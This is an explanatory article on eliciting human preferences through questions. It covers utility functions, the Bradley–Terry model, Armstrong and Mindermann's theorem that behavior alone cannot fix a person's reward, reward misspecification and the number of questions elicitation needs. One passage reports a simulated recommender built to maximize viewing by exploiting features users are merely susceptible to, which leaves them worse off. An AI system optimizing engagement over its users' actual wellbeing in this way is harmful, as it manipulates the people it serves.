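# Eliciting human preferences by asking questions: theoretical limits and what well-chosen questions can recover

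## What it means to elicit a preference

Preference elicitation means trying to find out what a person wants by asking questions and drawing inferences from the answers. Economists use it to predict how people will spend or how much risk they will take. Analysts use it to help clients make hard decisions, and software developers use it so that a program can act on someone's behalf. A question may be as simple as a choice between two flights, but drawing inferences from the answers is harder because people leave things out, answer carelessly and sometimes have no settled view until someone asks.

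*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. This follows the instruction but leaves the traveler unhappy, because they cared about the layover and had not thought to rule out a long one. A few good questions would have helped the agent discover that preference before booking.

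### Preferences, utilities and noisy answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person prefers X to Y. The comparison separates preference from desire. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that psychologists take a desire to concern a single object. Wanting a window seat is a desire, but if the choice is between a window seat at the back and an aisle seat at the front, a travel assistant needs to know which the traveller prefers before it can book.

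A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. For any finite list of options, such a function exists if the person's preferences are complete (for any two options, they prefer one or are indifferent) and transitive (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C). Only the order of the numbers matters. If someone prefers a direct flight to a one-stop flight, and a one-stop flight to one with an overnight layover, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking just as well as 900, 7 and −4.

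Distances between utilities become meaningful when the options include gambles and the person values each gamble at its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Arbital's *Utility function* gives an example in which no ice cream is worth 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. An even chance of chocolate or nothing is then worth 4, vanilla for certain 5, and a 70 percent chance of chocolate 5.6. Doubling every utility changes these values to 8, 10 and 11.2, while adding 5 instead changes them to 9, 10 and 10.6. These changes affect only the unit and the zero point, which are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. They preserve the order of the options and the one substantive fact in the numbers, that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60 percent as large as the step from nothing to vanilla.

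Most methods build a trip's utility from attributes such as price, duration and departure time. The simplest version is a linear utility, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results. Take a traveler whose utility falls by 0.01 for each dollar and by 0.4 for each hour. A direct flight at $600 taking 8 hours scores −6 − 3.2 = −9.2. A one-stop flight at $450 taking 14 hours scores −4.5 − 5.6 = −10.1. Fixed weights require the strong assumption that the effect of one attribute doesn't depend on the others, which is false for a traveler who minds long flights only when they run through the night.

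A query is one question put to the person, and a response model is the assumed link between what the person wants and what they answer, errors included. Some such model is unavoidable. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's observation from 1969 that people who face the same pair repeatedly choose one option on some occasions and the other on others, even with no sign that their tastes have changed. The most common response model for choices between two options is the Bradley–Terry model:

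P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The two flights differ in utility by 0.9. Since exp(−0.9) is about 0.41, the chance that the traveler picks the direct flight is 1/(1 + 0.41), or about 71 percent. It would be 50 percent if the utilities were equal and about 95 percent if they differed by 3. Mistakes therefore become rarer as the difference in utility grows.

Adding 20 to both utilities leaves the predicted share at 71 percent, because the formula uses only the difference between them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that analysts therefore fix the level by convention, for instance by making all the utilities sum to zero. Doubling both utilities raises the difference to 1.8 and the predicted share to 86 percent, because the formula holds the amount of noise constant. If the noise doubled too, the prediction would stay at 71 percent. An analyst therefore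 cannot tell strong preferences with noisy answers from weak preferences with careful ones by looking at choices alone, which is why the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Decision-Aid Methodologies* (2016), a set of lecture slides on choice models, has the analyst set the scale arbitrarily.

According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo first documented the model in 1928, for chess, before it had its current name. Its uses now range from educational assessment to training large language models.

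### What different questions reveal

An assistant can ask a traveler about the same preference in several ways. These differ in how much a reliable answer reveals and in how much work the traveler has to do to answer.

| Query | Example | What a reliable answer reveals | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | "The direct flight at $600 or the one-stop at $450?" | Which is better, and nothing about by how much | Weigh two whole options |
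| Ranking | "Put these five flights in order." | The order within all ten pairs | Hold many options in mind |
| Rating | "Score this flight from 1 to 10." | A rough strength of liking | Keep a private scale steady |
| Naming a price | "How much extra would you pay to fly direct?" | Strength of preference, in money | Turn a liking into a sum |
| Choosing between gambles | "The one-stop for certain, or a 70% chance of the direct flight and a 30% chance of an overnight layover?" | Distances between utilities, mixed with attitude to risk | Reason about probabilities |
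| Open question | "What matters to you in a trip?" | Considerations and exceptions the asker had not listed | Know one's own wants and put them into words |

Ranking twenty flights puts all 190 pairs in order at once. But *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) cautions that although rankings and pairwise choices would agree for a fully rational person, they are very unlikely to agree in practice, partly because people favor items at the beginning and end of a list. Ratings have a related weakness, because people judge an object differently on its own than beside an alternative. Franklin and colleagues add that recommender systems have widely abandoned ratings because ratings predict users' behavior less well than past behavior does.

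Naming a price is an example of a valuation task, the term *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) uses for a task in which a person states the value that makes two options equally good. That value may be a sum of money, such as the guaranteed amount worth as much to the person as a 60 percent chance of winning 30, or it may be a prize or a probability. An experimenter can ask for the value outright or use a multiple price list, a column of pairwise choices in which only one quantity changes from row to row. The value lies between the quantities in the two rows between which the person switches options. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) proposes that an AI agent could show its user such a list, during setup or later use, to learn how much expected value the user would give up for greater certainty.

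Questions about gambles are awkward to answer, but they recover how strongly someone prefers one option to another, which ordinary choices leave open. In the table's example, we can set the utility of the overnight layover at 0 and that of the direct flight at 1, then vary the odds until the traveler is indifferent between the gamble and the one-stop flight. If that happens at a 70 percent chance of the direct flight, the one-stop flight has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. This calculation holds only for someone who values gambles by their expected utility, and many people routinely do not. Ellis and Huang describe a well-known pattern in which people choose a guaranteed prize over a larger one that is only likely, then switch to the larger prize when the experimenter shrinks both chances by the same factor.

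The form of a question also affects the preference it elicits. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study by Tversky and colleagues on two programs for a polluted beach, a complete cleanup at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them directly, 48 percent took the complete cleanup. Another 170 people saw one program in full and filled in the missing figure that would make the other equally good. Only 12 percent gave figures that implied a preference for the complete cleanup. Part of such a gap may come from errors, since O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect the same noise in different kinds of question. A response model that fits choices therefore cannot be assumed to fit prices.

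Open questions require people to know their own preferences, and Ellis and Huang measured how difficult this is. Their 267 American participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then chose between 13 new pairs. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 percent of the new choices from a participant's earlier choices, and another predicted 71 percent from the written instructions. Two observed choices were enough to match the instructions' predictive accuracy. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choice data, so the difficulty lay in writing the instructions, not in any limit of language. Lotteries favor choice data, though, because every relevant attribute is on the screen, whereas a traveler with a bad knee has to mention it before anyone can ask about legroom.

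### Stated and revealed preferences

Stated preferences are those a person reports when asked. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from what the person does, an approach the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to avoid talk of mental states. Both kinds of evidence can mislead. People may misreport what they want or respond to the wording of the question. Behavior depends on the options available and the circumstances of the choice. For example, someone who often takes overnight flights may like low fares or may have an employer with a small budget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the only fruit left, but would take it if there were also an orange. Someone who saw only the first choice would conclude that the guest does not like apples.

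An assistant's designers also have to decide which of these it should serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes an AI that follows a person's instructions from one that follows their intentions, their revealed preferences or their ideal preferences. The flight with the terrible layover matched the person's instructions but wasn't what they intended.

Economists try to combine the honesty of behavior with the control of a questionnaire by paying people according to their answers. A hypothetical answer has no consequences for participants, so they may answer hastily, try to look good or try to influence the researcher. *Measuring utility by a single-response sequential method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) describes a standard remedy. Suppose a participant owns a lounge voucher worth $40 to them and must name the lowest price they would accept.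 The experimenter draws a price at random. If it is above the named price, the participant sells at the drawn price; otherwise they keep the voucher. Naming $50 risks missing a sale at $45, and naming $30 risks a sale at $35, so $40 is the best answer. Ellis and Huang applied the same principle to written instructions by letting the agents' choices determine some participants' bonuses. Payment gives people a reason to answer truthfully, but it cannot give them a definite preference if they lack one. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes growing evidence that the prices people name shift with the range of prices the experimenter might draw, although the best answer does not depend on that range.

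### What to choose, and how to choose it

All the questions so far concern substantive preferences, which are preferences about outcomes, such as a cheap flight over a fast one. A travel assistant that knew all of these would still need to know the user's procedural preferences, which are preferences about how to reach a decision. These cover which rules to follow, who decides, when to ask, and how to settle conflicts between the user's own answers. For example, the assistant needs to know whether it may buy a ticket without asking, and up to what price, and whether it must follow the employer's travel policy when the user would enjoy something more expensive. It also needs to know what to do if the user chose an overnight flight in March but wrote in April that they never fly overnight. It could follow the later answer, follow the actual choice, or ask the user again.

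Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, argued from evidence across the social sciences that people value the procedures behind outcomes as well as the outcomes. Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen, in *Purely procedural preferences*, isolated this preference by comparing three procedures for splitting a sum of money between two people. In one, the second person's consent changes nothing. In another, they consent without seeing the proposed split, and in the third, they see it before consenting. Even participants whose own actions and beliefs implied the same payoffs under each procedure would pay to have one rather than another. The experiment rules out the idea that people care about procedures only for the outcomes they produce, though splitting money with a stranger is very different from delegating to software.

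An economist can always remove the distinction by describing outcomes more finely, so that "a $600 ticket bought after asking" and "a $600 ticket bought without asking" become two outcomes with two utilities. This is formally sound, but it does not help an assistant whose queries compare only fares and durations. However many such queries the user answers, the assistant cannot learn which of the two tickets the user prefers.

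Some procedural preferences also affect how to interpret the substantive evidence. Cailloux and Destercke imagine a recruiter who discovers that their past hiring was biased against one social group and wants a decision model that doesn't reproduce those choices. Franklin and colleagues call such preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences, and add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

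### From measuring utility to assistants that ask

Economists once treated utility as a quantity of pleasure. Around the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure it accurately and that social scientists should rely only on comparisons between options. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to infer the relative distances between utilities from choices between gambles. In 1931, Louis Thurstone ran what O'Donoghue and colleagues call the original economic experiment. In the 1990s and 2000s, computer scientists took up preference elicitation for software that supports or makes decisions. The 2002 paper *Vote Elicitation* called it "a central problem in AI."

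Comparisons then became training data. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this use from simulated control tasks in 2017 to language models trained in 2019 on people's picks from batches of four texts. Summarizers and general chat models trained on pairwise choices followed. Developers pool those choices across many crowdworkers, so the result doesn't describe any individual user. In more recent work, such as *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), the language model itself questions the person it will serve.

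For such an assistant, the evidence still has to answer three questions: whether people have stable preferences to find, whether their answers can identify those preferences, and how many questions that takes. On the first, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the training method, acknowledges that everything in it assumes human preferences exist in some form. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) counts forming preferences as part of elicitation, since people may be unaware of a preference before someone asks. The second question arises because quite different wants, combined with different errors, may produce the same answers. As for the third, comparing twenty flights pair by pair would take up to 190 questions, more than any traveler will answer to book one trip. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, estimates that choosing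 comparisons well could save 80 percent of the cost of collecting them, which would still leave 38.

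## What no set of answers can settle

Suppose a traveler answers every question an assistant could ask, and the assistant also learns what they would book in any circumstances. It could then predict the traveler's answers and bookings perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the assistant still could not infer what the traveler wants without an assumption that no observation can supply.

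### Any reward fits any behavior

Their model divides a person into two parts. The reward function R does the job of a utility function, giving a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all the person's good judgment, mistakes and biases. A planner is therefore a response model in its most general form. The behavior π is a complete list of what the person does in every situation, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if

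p(R) = π

The observer already knows all of π and how the environment works, so further data cannot help. The observer still has to split π back into p and R.

The theorem is that for every behavior π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. The behavior therefore excludes no reward function. As Gorman and Armstrong (2022) explain in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, a planner and a reward together contain strictly more information than the behavior they produce, so the additional information has to come from a source other than the behavior.

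An assistant that has to act anyway can try to limit its regret, which is the value of the best course of action under the person's true reward minus the value of the course the assistant took. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

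The bound follows from symmetry. Take the reward R under which the gap D between the best and worst courses of action is widest. The value of the assistant's course lies between the two, so it is at least D/2 below the best or at least D/2 above the worst. In the first case, its regret under R is at least D/2. In the second, its regret is at least D/2 under −R, which reverses every value and so makes the worst course the best. The behavior excludes neither R nor −R. For example, an assistant that flips a coin between two flights, one worth 1 and the other −1, meets the bound exactly. Its expected value is 0 when it could have had 1, so its regret is 1, half the largest possible regret of 2. This is a worst case, though, and a sensible guess may usually do far better.

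### Three readings of a tea drinker

Someone always picks tea over coffee and, when asked, says "I prefer tea." At least three accounts fit.

| Reading | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Where the choice and the sentence come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | The person picks the better drink and tells the truth |
| Anti-rational | 0 | 1 | The person picks the worse drink and says the opposite of the truth |
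| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | The person picks tea and says the sentence out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build pairs like these for any behavior. They call these pairs degenerate because building them requires no insight into the person. The first combines the indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward R_π that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third puts a minus sign in front of both the greedy planner and R_π. The negated planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, which under −R_π is whatever the person does.

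The greedy pair contains much less information about what the person wants than the rational reading does, though the two look alike in the table. It assigns a reward of 1 to everything the person does, including choosing tea. The person would therefore receive 1 at every moment of any life they might lead, even one in which nobody offers them tea, so an assistant that adopted this reading would have no reason to make them any.

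Recommender systems that treat whatever a user watches as wanted make a related mistake, and Gorman and Armstrong simulated its effects. In their model, a user's chance of finishing a video depends on five features the user enjoys and five to which they are merely susceptible, such as cliffhangers. A system given both sets of features and built to maximize viewing got users to finish about 77 percent of its videos, but left them at about −2.4 on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else. A system that chose the video each user would most enjoy got users to finish only 46 percent, but left them at about +3. Gorman and Armstrong could separate enjoyment from susceptibility because they had written both into the simulation.

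### Answers are behavior too

Asking more questions does not show which reading is correct. If we ask the tea drinker whether they ever choose the drink they like less, they say no. On the anti-rational reading, this answer is again the opposite of the truth, and on the indifferent reading, they would say no whatever they wanted. Answers are behavior too, so each question only adds to π, and the proof still applies.

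A learner could treat everything people say as more human output to predict. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares such "speech acts" to a dishonest politician's speech, whose literal content nobody should take as information. The same point applies to psychology papers, encyclopedias and the behavior of everyone alive.

Asking becomes informative once we assume how answers relate to wants. Suppose the tea drinker picks tea nine times in ten, and we add a factor β to the Bradley–Terry model:

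P(choose tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(tea) − u(coffee))))

A 90 percent share for tea requires β(u(tea) − u(coffee)) to equal ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, tea is better by 2.2. If β is −1, coffee is better by 2.2, and the model fits exactly as well. Analysts usually take β to be positive, which assumes that people choose what they want more often than not. This mild assumption implies that the person prefers tea, but no number of observed choices could establish the assumption itself.

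Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They see their theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) uses the same argument against learning values from any record of human choices, and adds that assuming a utility function at all is a normative commitment.

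### Why simplicity does not decide

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work here. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Given the simplest planner-reward pair compatible with the behavior, one short instruction produces π by applying the planner to the reward. A few more short instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs, for instance by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a zero reward. The description of each degenerate pair is therefore longer than that of the simplest pair by at most a small constant, c.

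An account in which the person wants the exact opposite of what they actually want is almost as simple as the true one, since it adds only two minus signs. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), which is π. If (p, R) is the true account of the tea drinker, then (−p, −R) is an account in which they dislike everything they actually like and consistently pursue what they dislike.

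All this depends on a programming language that expresses these instructions briefly. Anyone could design a language in which the true pair takes one character and every other pair takes a million characters. Translating between two languages changes lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their results for languages in which the constructions add at most c to the length, and leave the question of how small c must be to intuition.

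Simplicity favors the degenerate pairs outright only if the true pair is considerably longer than they are. Support for this step is weaker still. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture it, since proving it would require a formal definition of a sensible pair, which would probably solve the whole problem. They argue that a sensible account of someone's biases needs a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that judgments of rationality differ between cultures and individuals, and even within one person over time.

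These points establish that the true pair is complicated, but human behavior is complicated too. If people act by combining wants with a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behavior may do the same, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one. This objection is weaker against the double negation, which doesn't depend on the true pair being long. The true pair would still be a few symbols shorter, and how much that difference matters again depends on the language.

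Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the zero-reward pair is still about as simple as the behavior itself. If only the reward has to be simple, the zero reward qualifies, and if only the planner has to be simple, the greedy planner qualifies. In a talk on the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behavior tend to be ones in which people are fully rational and every decision they make is the best they could have made.

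### Ambiguities that better data can reduce

Two milder ambiguities are easy to confuse with this one. The first comes from the arbitrary unit and zero point of a utility function, which do not affect which option is best. The second arises when the person has faced too few kinds of choice. A traveler who always takes the 8 a.m. flight may like early starts, or may like the only airline that flies at 8. Offering that airline's evening flight would help show which. For someone who always chooses optimally, observing choices in every possible environment would remove the second ambiguity. It would not help with the tea drinker, because π already specifies what they would do in every situation.

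*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behavior, gives an example of a reward that fits a person's choices without explaining them. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If someone picks tea 90 percent of the time and coffee otherwise, tea gets −0.11 and coffee −2.30, and the standard response model then predicts tea exactly 90 percent of the time. These rewards only restate the observed frequencies, so they don't show what the person would do if the consequences of their choices changed. Experiments that change those consequences can help identify the person's actual reward.

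*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly what remains ambiguous when the observer knows the response model. One model it studies, Boltzmann rationality, extends the Bradley–Terry idea to sequences of decisions. In this model, a person takes an action more often the higher its long-run value. Two changes to the reward leave such a person's behavior the same.

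The first changes how a reward is spread over an action's possible results but keeps its average the same. Suppose a train is on time 90 percent of the time. A traveler who values punctual arrival at 1 and late arrival at 0 expects 0.9 from it. Another traveler, who values either arrival at 0.9, expects the same, so the two travelers both prefer the train to a bus worth 0.8. If the train starts running late half the time, the traveler who cares about punctuality expects only 0.5 and takes the bus, while the other still expects 0.9 and stays on the train.

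The other change adds a reward for entering a situation and an offsetting penalty for leaving it. Suppose a person discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. A reward of 9 for entering an airport lounge and a penalty of 10 for leaving one step later then cancel out, since 10 × 0.9 = 9. For someone with a discount factor of 0.8, the penalty is equivalent to only 8 on entry, so the lounge appears to offer a gain of 1.

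Neither change alters the ranking of courses of action, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate therefore consider this ambiguity unproblematic in the setting where the learning took place. They prove that no such guarantee exists in any other setting. Even if two environments differ only slightly, rewards that produce identical behavior in one can be as far apart as their measure allows in the other. If the person always chooses optimally, the observer learns less even in the original setting, because choosing the best flight doesn't show how the others compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that the rewards developers learn from pairwise comparisons to train language models are useful, but only partially identified and limited to the kinds of comparison in the data.

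### How much people have to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. Every day, people work out what their friends want, and they often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Gorman and Armstrong give an example that most would find too obvious to state: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that is not a good thing. Other assumptions concern how to settle conflicts among a person's preferences. They think writing out the full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

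Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how many such assumptions a machine would need. On the optimistic view, a few labeled examples might be enough, such as a case of bias marked as bias and the statement that people are at least weakly rational. The machine could learn from these what people mean by a preference, and learn the rest from the literature on human psychology. On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. The tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a price is formally very close to a taste, and quite different from racial bias. The machine would then sort the labeled examples correctly but get new ones wrong, and greater intelligence would not help. Nobody has settled which view is right, and the success of ordinary conversation supports the optimistic one only if machines can acquire the assumptions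 that people bring to it.

Comparing different kinds of evidence may mean fewer assumptions are needed. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their statements, and the difference may expose a bias. But this still requires assuming that the difference comes from bias and not from a preference that people are reluctant to admit.

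Another approach is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her call fits both accounts, although the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program whose variables meant what their names suggest, reading the code would show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but a human brain has no labeled variables.

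The most direct solution is to specify the response model in advance. Gorman and Armstrong posit that anyone who knows both the planner and the behavior can deduce the reward, except for preferences that could never affect any action. The planner must also respond to rewards, because knowing that someone acts purely out of habit reveals nothing about what they want. Researchers who don't know the whole response model often assume its general form and estimate the details. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing repeated games, estimating their preferences together with features of their decision-making, such as how heavily they discount later rounds. π cannot separate preferences from decision-making on its own, so the estimates also depend on the assumed form and the starting probabilities.

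### What a slightly wrong response model costs

Any response model simple enough to use will be wrong in some respects. *Human irrationality* (2021) measured the effect of a wrong model in simulations by giving the learner either the correct model of a biased person or the standard assumption of noisy rationality. Using the wrong model made the inferred reward far less accurate than the biases did. For instance, a shortsighted person may walk toward a small prize because they cannot see a larger one, and a learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the larger prize is worth little to them.

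A system can also badly misjudge people's preferences if it is wrong about which options they had. If a shopper cannot properly assess the cheaper of two packages, a robot that does not realize this will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) uses this example and finds that in the most extreme case the robot's estimate moves strongly toward the opposite of the true reward. A travel assistant could make the same error if it assumed that a traveler had seen flights that their employer's booking site hid.

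It is less clear whether a small error in the assumed model of human behavior can make the inferred reward badly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that when actions vary continuously, any set of observations is compatible with a person whose behavior differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs a person who is extremely fond of the exact actions in the data but not of nearly identical ones. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely.

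Hong and colleagues' optimistic result relies on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as one reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive cannot become more attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the divergence between the person's real behavior and the assumed model. But the bound can be very loose. When the person misunderstands how the environment works, their upper bound on the divergence grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This term is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

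The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play toward the way these people really played, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward. However, the only unknown in the reward was the pad's horizontal position.

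Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, objecting that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best and measure error by a distance that can be small even between very different rewards. Their own measure runs from 0, when two rewards rank all courses of action identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposites. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can still recover the full ranking if it is wrong about how noisy the person is, but not if it is wrong about anything else. If it only needs to find the best course of action, the person can follow any response model in which every action is possible and the best one is always the most likely. But an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor or the environment can produce an error of about 0.5, which means the learned reward is nearly unrelated to the true one.

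The airport lounge example shows how such a small mistake can matter. If the true discount factor is 0.9 and the learner uses 0.89, a bonus of 9 and a later charge of 10 leave a false gain of only 0.1. But the data do not limit the size of the bonus, and a bonus of 9,000 with a later charge of 10,000 leaves a false gain of 100. Hong and colleagues exclude such arbitrary bonuses by assuming that the reward is unique. An assistant that estimates a few weights on price and duration is therefore closer to their case, while one that learns a very flexible reward function is more exposed to the problem Skalse and Abate describe. Both papers' pessimistic results describe worst cases, and neither paper establishes how often they occur.

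Pairwise questions have a problem of their own, because people pay closer attention to some comparisons than to others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the usual way of training language models on human choices treats all errors as uniform noise, and proposes letting the assumed reliability vary with the context. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, expresses the log-odds of choosing option i over option j (the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities) as

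log-odds = η + β(R(i) − R(j))

Here β is the attention the person pays to this pair, and η is a default tendency, such as favoring whichever option looks familiar. Both can differ from pair to pair. For any answers and any candidate reward, some choice of η makes the reward fit the answers perfectly, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result also holds for the most common kind of query. For example, an even split may mean that two options are equally good, or that people missed a large difference between them.

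In an example adapted from Xing, 100 travelers compare each pair of three flights. Flight A is best, B is second and C is worst. A's advantages are in the small print, so only 60 travelers choose it over B and 60 over C. C's drawbacks are obvious beside B, so 88 choose B over C. The majority picks the better flight in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B wins 128 comparisons in total and A wins 120.

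Something similar may happen in practice. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots' answers is better, Xing found cyclic patterns that exceed sampling noise and that no single set of scores can reproduce. Helping voters notice the differences that matter could correct the distortion, but collecting more votes of the same kind would not. In a separate perceptual task, Xing found that response times and eye movements provide information that the choices alone do not.

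## How many questions are needed

Suppose the traveler answers every question honestly and never makes a mistake, so the assistant can trust each answer. The number of answers the assistant needs is the query complexity of its method.

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, because in the worst case it leaves at least half of the possibilities. Ten flights can be ranked in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, but 21 answers can distinguish only 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. Any method that ranks ten flights through yes/no questions therefore needs at least 22 questions in the worst case, since log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8.

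A simple method comes close to this. The assistant keeps a ranked list and asks the user to compare each new flight with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes at most 25 comparisons for ten flights and 69 for twenty, where the minimum is 62. Comparing every pair of twenty flights would take 190.

Sometimes every method needs far more questions than the bit count. Naming the best of ten flights takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, but finding it takes nine pairwise comparisons, because every flight except the best has to lose at least once and each comparison produces one loser.

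### How structure changes the count

Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and the person likes them less the further they are from a favorite point, in either direction. Suppose ten flights leave hourly from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. and the traveler has an ideal departure time. Their last choice must be either the earliest flight or the latest. The assistant can ask which of these two they prefer, remove the other and repeat, which ranks all ten flights in nine comparisons. No method can do better, since there are 2⁹ = 512 single-peaked rankings. Finding the favorite alone takes four comparisons, because asking about the 10 a.m. and 11 a.m. flights shows which half of the list it is in, and the assistant can then split that half the same way. Neither method works for a traveler who likes early mornings and afternoons but hates to leave at ten.

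Structure of this kind also matters for groups. Shah and Yu (2026) note in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* that most interesting voting rules require everyone's complete ranking in the worst case unless preferences have some structure. They cite Vincent Conitzer's 2007 work on single-peaked preferences.

Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2025), in *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, study voters who approve every candidate within some interval, such as a stretch of the political spectrum. With 150 candidates there are at most 11,326 such approval sets, so 14 yes/no answers could in principle identify a voter's set, while asking about every candidate takes 150. The researchers ask voters whether they approve a particular candidate and whether all the candidates they approve lie between two given points. The expected number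 of questions per voter grows logarithmically with the number of candidates, but the method requires the probability distribution of voters' intervals in advance.

A preference is conditional when what a person wants on one attribute depends on another. For example, a traveler may want an aisle seat by day and a window seat overnight. Suppose a trip has ten attributes with two possible values each, which gives 1,024 possible trips. If no preference depends on another attribute, ten questions show which value the traveler prefers on each. If each preference may depend on up to two attributes earlier in the list, learning them all takes up to 35 questions, and if it may depend on every earlier attribute, up to 1,023. Finding the best trip still takes only ten, because the assistant can settle the attributes in order. Once the traveler has chosen to fly overnight, the assistant doesn't have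 to ask about seats on daytime flights.

Bundles of goods are harder, because the number of bundles doubles with each item. Ten optional extras on a flight make 1,024 bundles, and thirty make more than a billion. Knowing that the traveler never minds getting more helps surprisingly little, because it only ranks a bundle above the smaller bundles it contains, and two different bundles of the same size never contain each other. Twenty extras make 184,756 bundles of exactly ten, and the traveler could find any collection of these acceptable and the others worthless. Learning which ones they accept would take 184,756 yes/no answers in the worst case.

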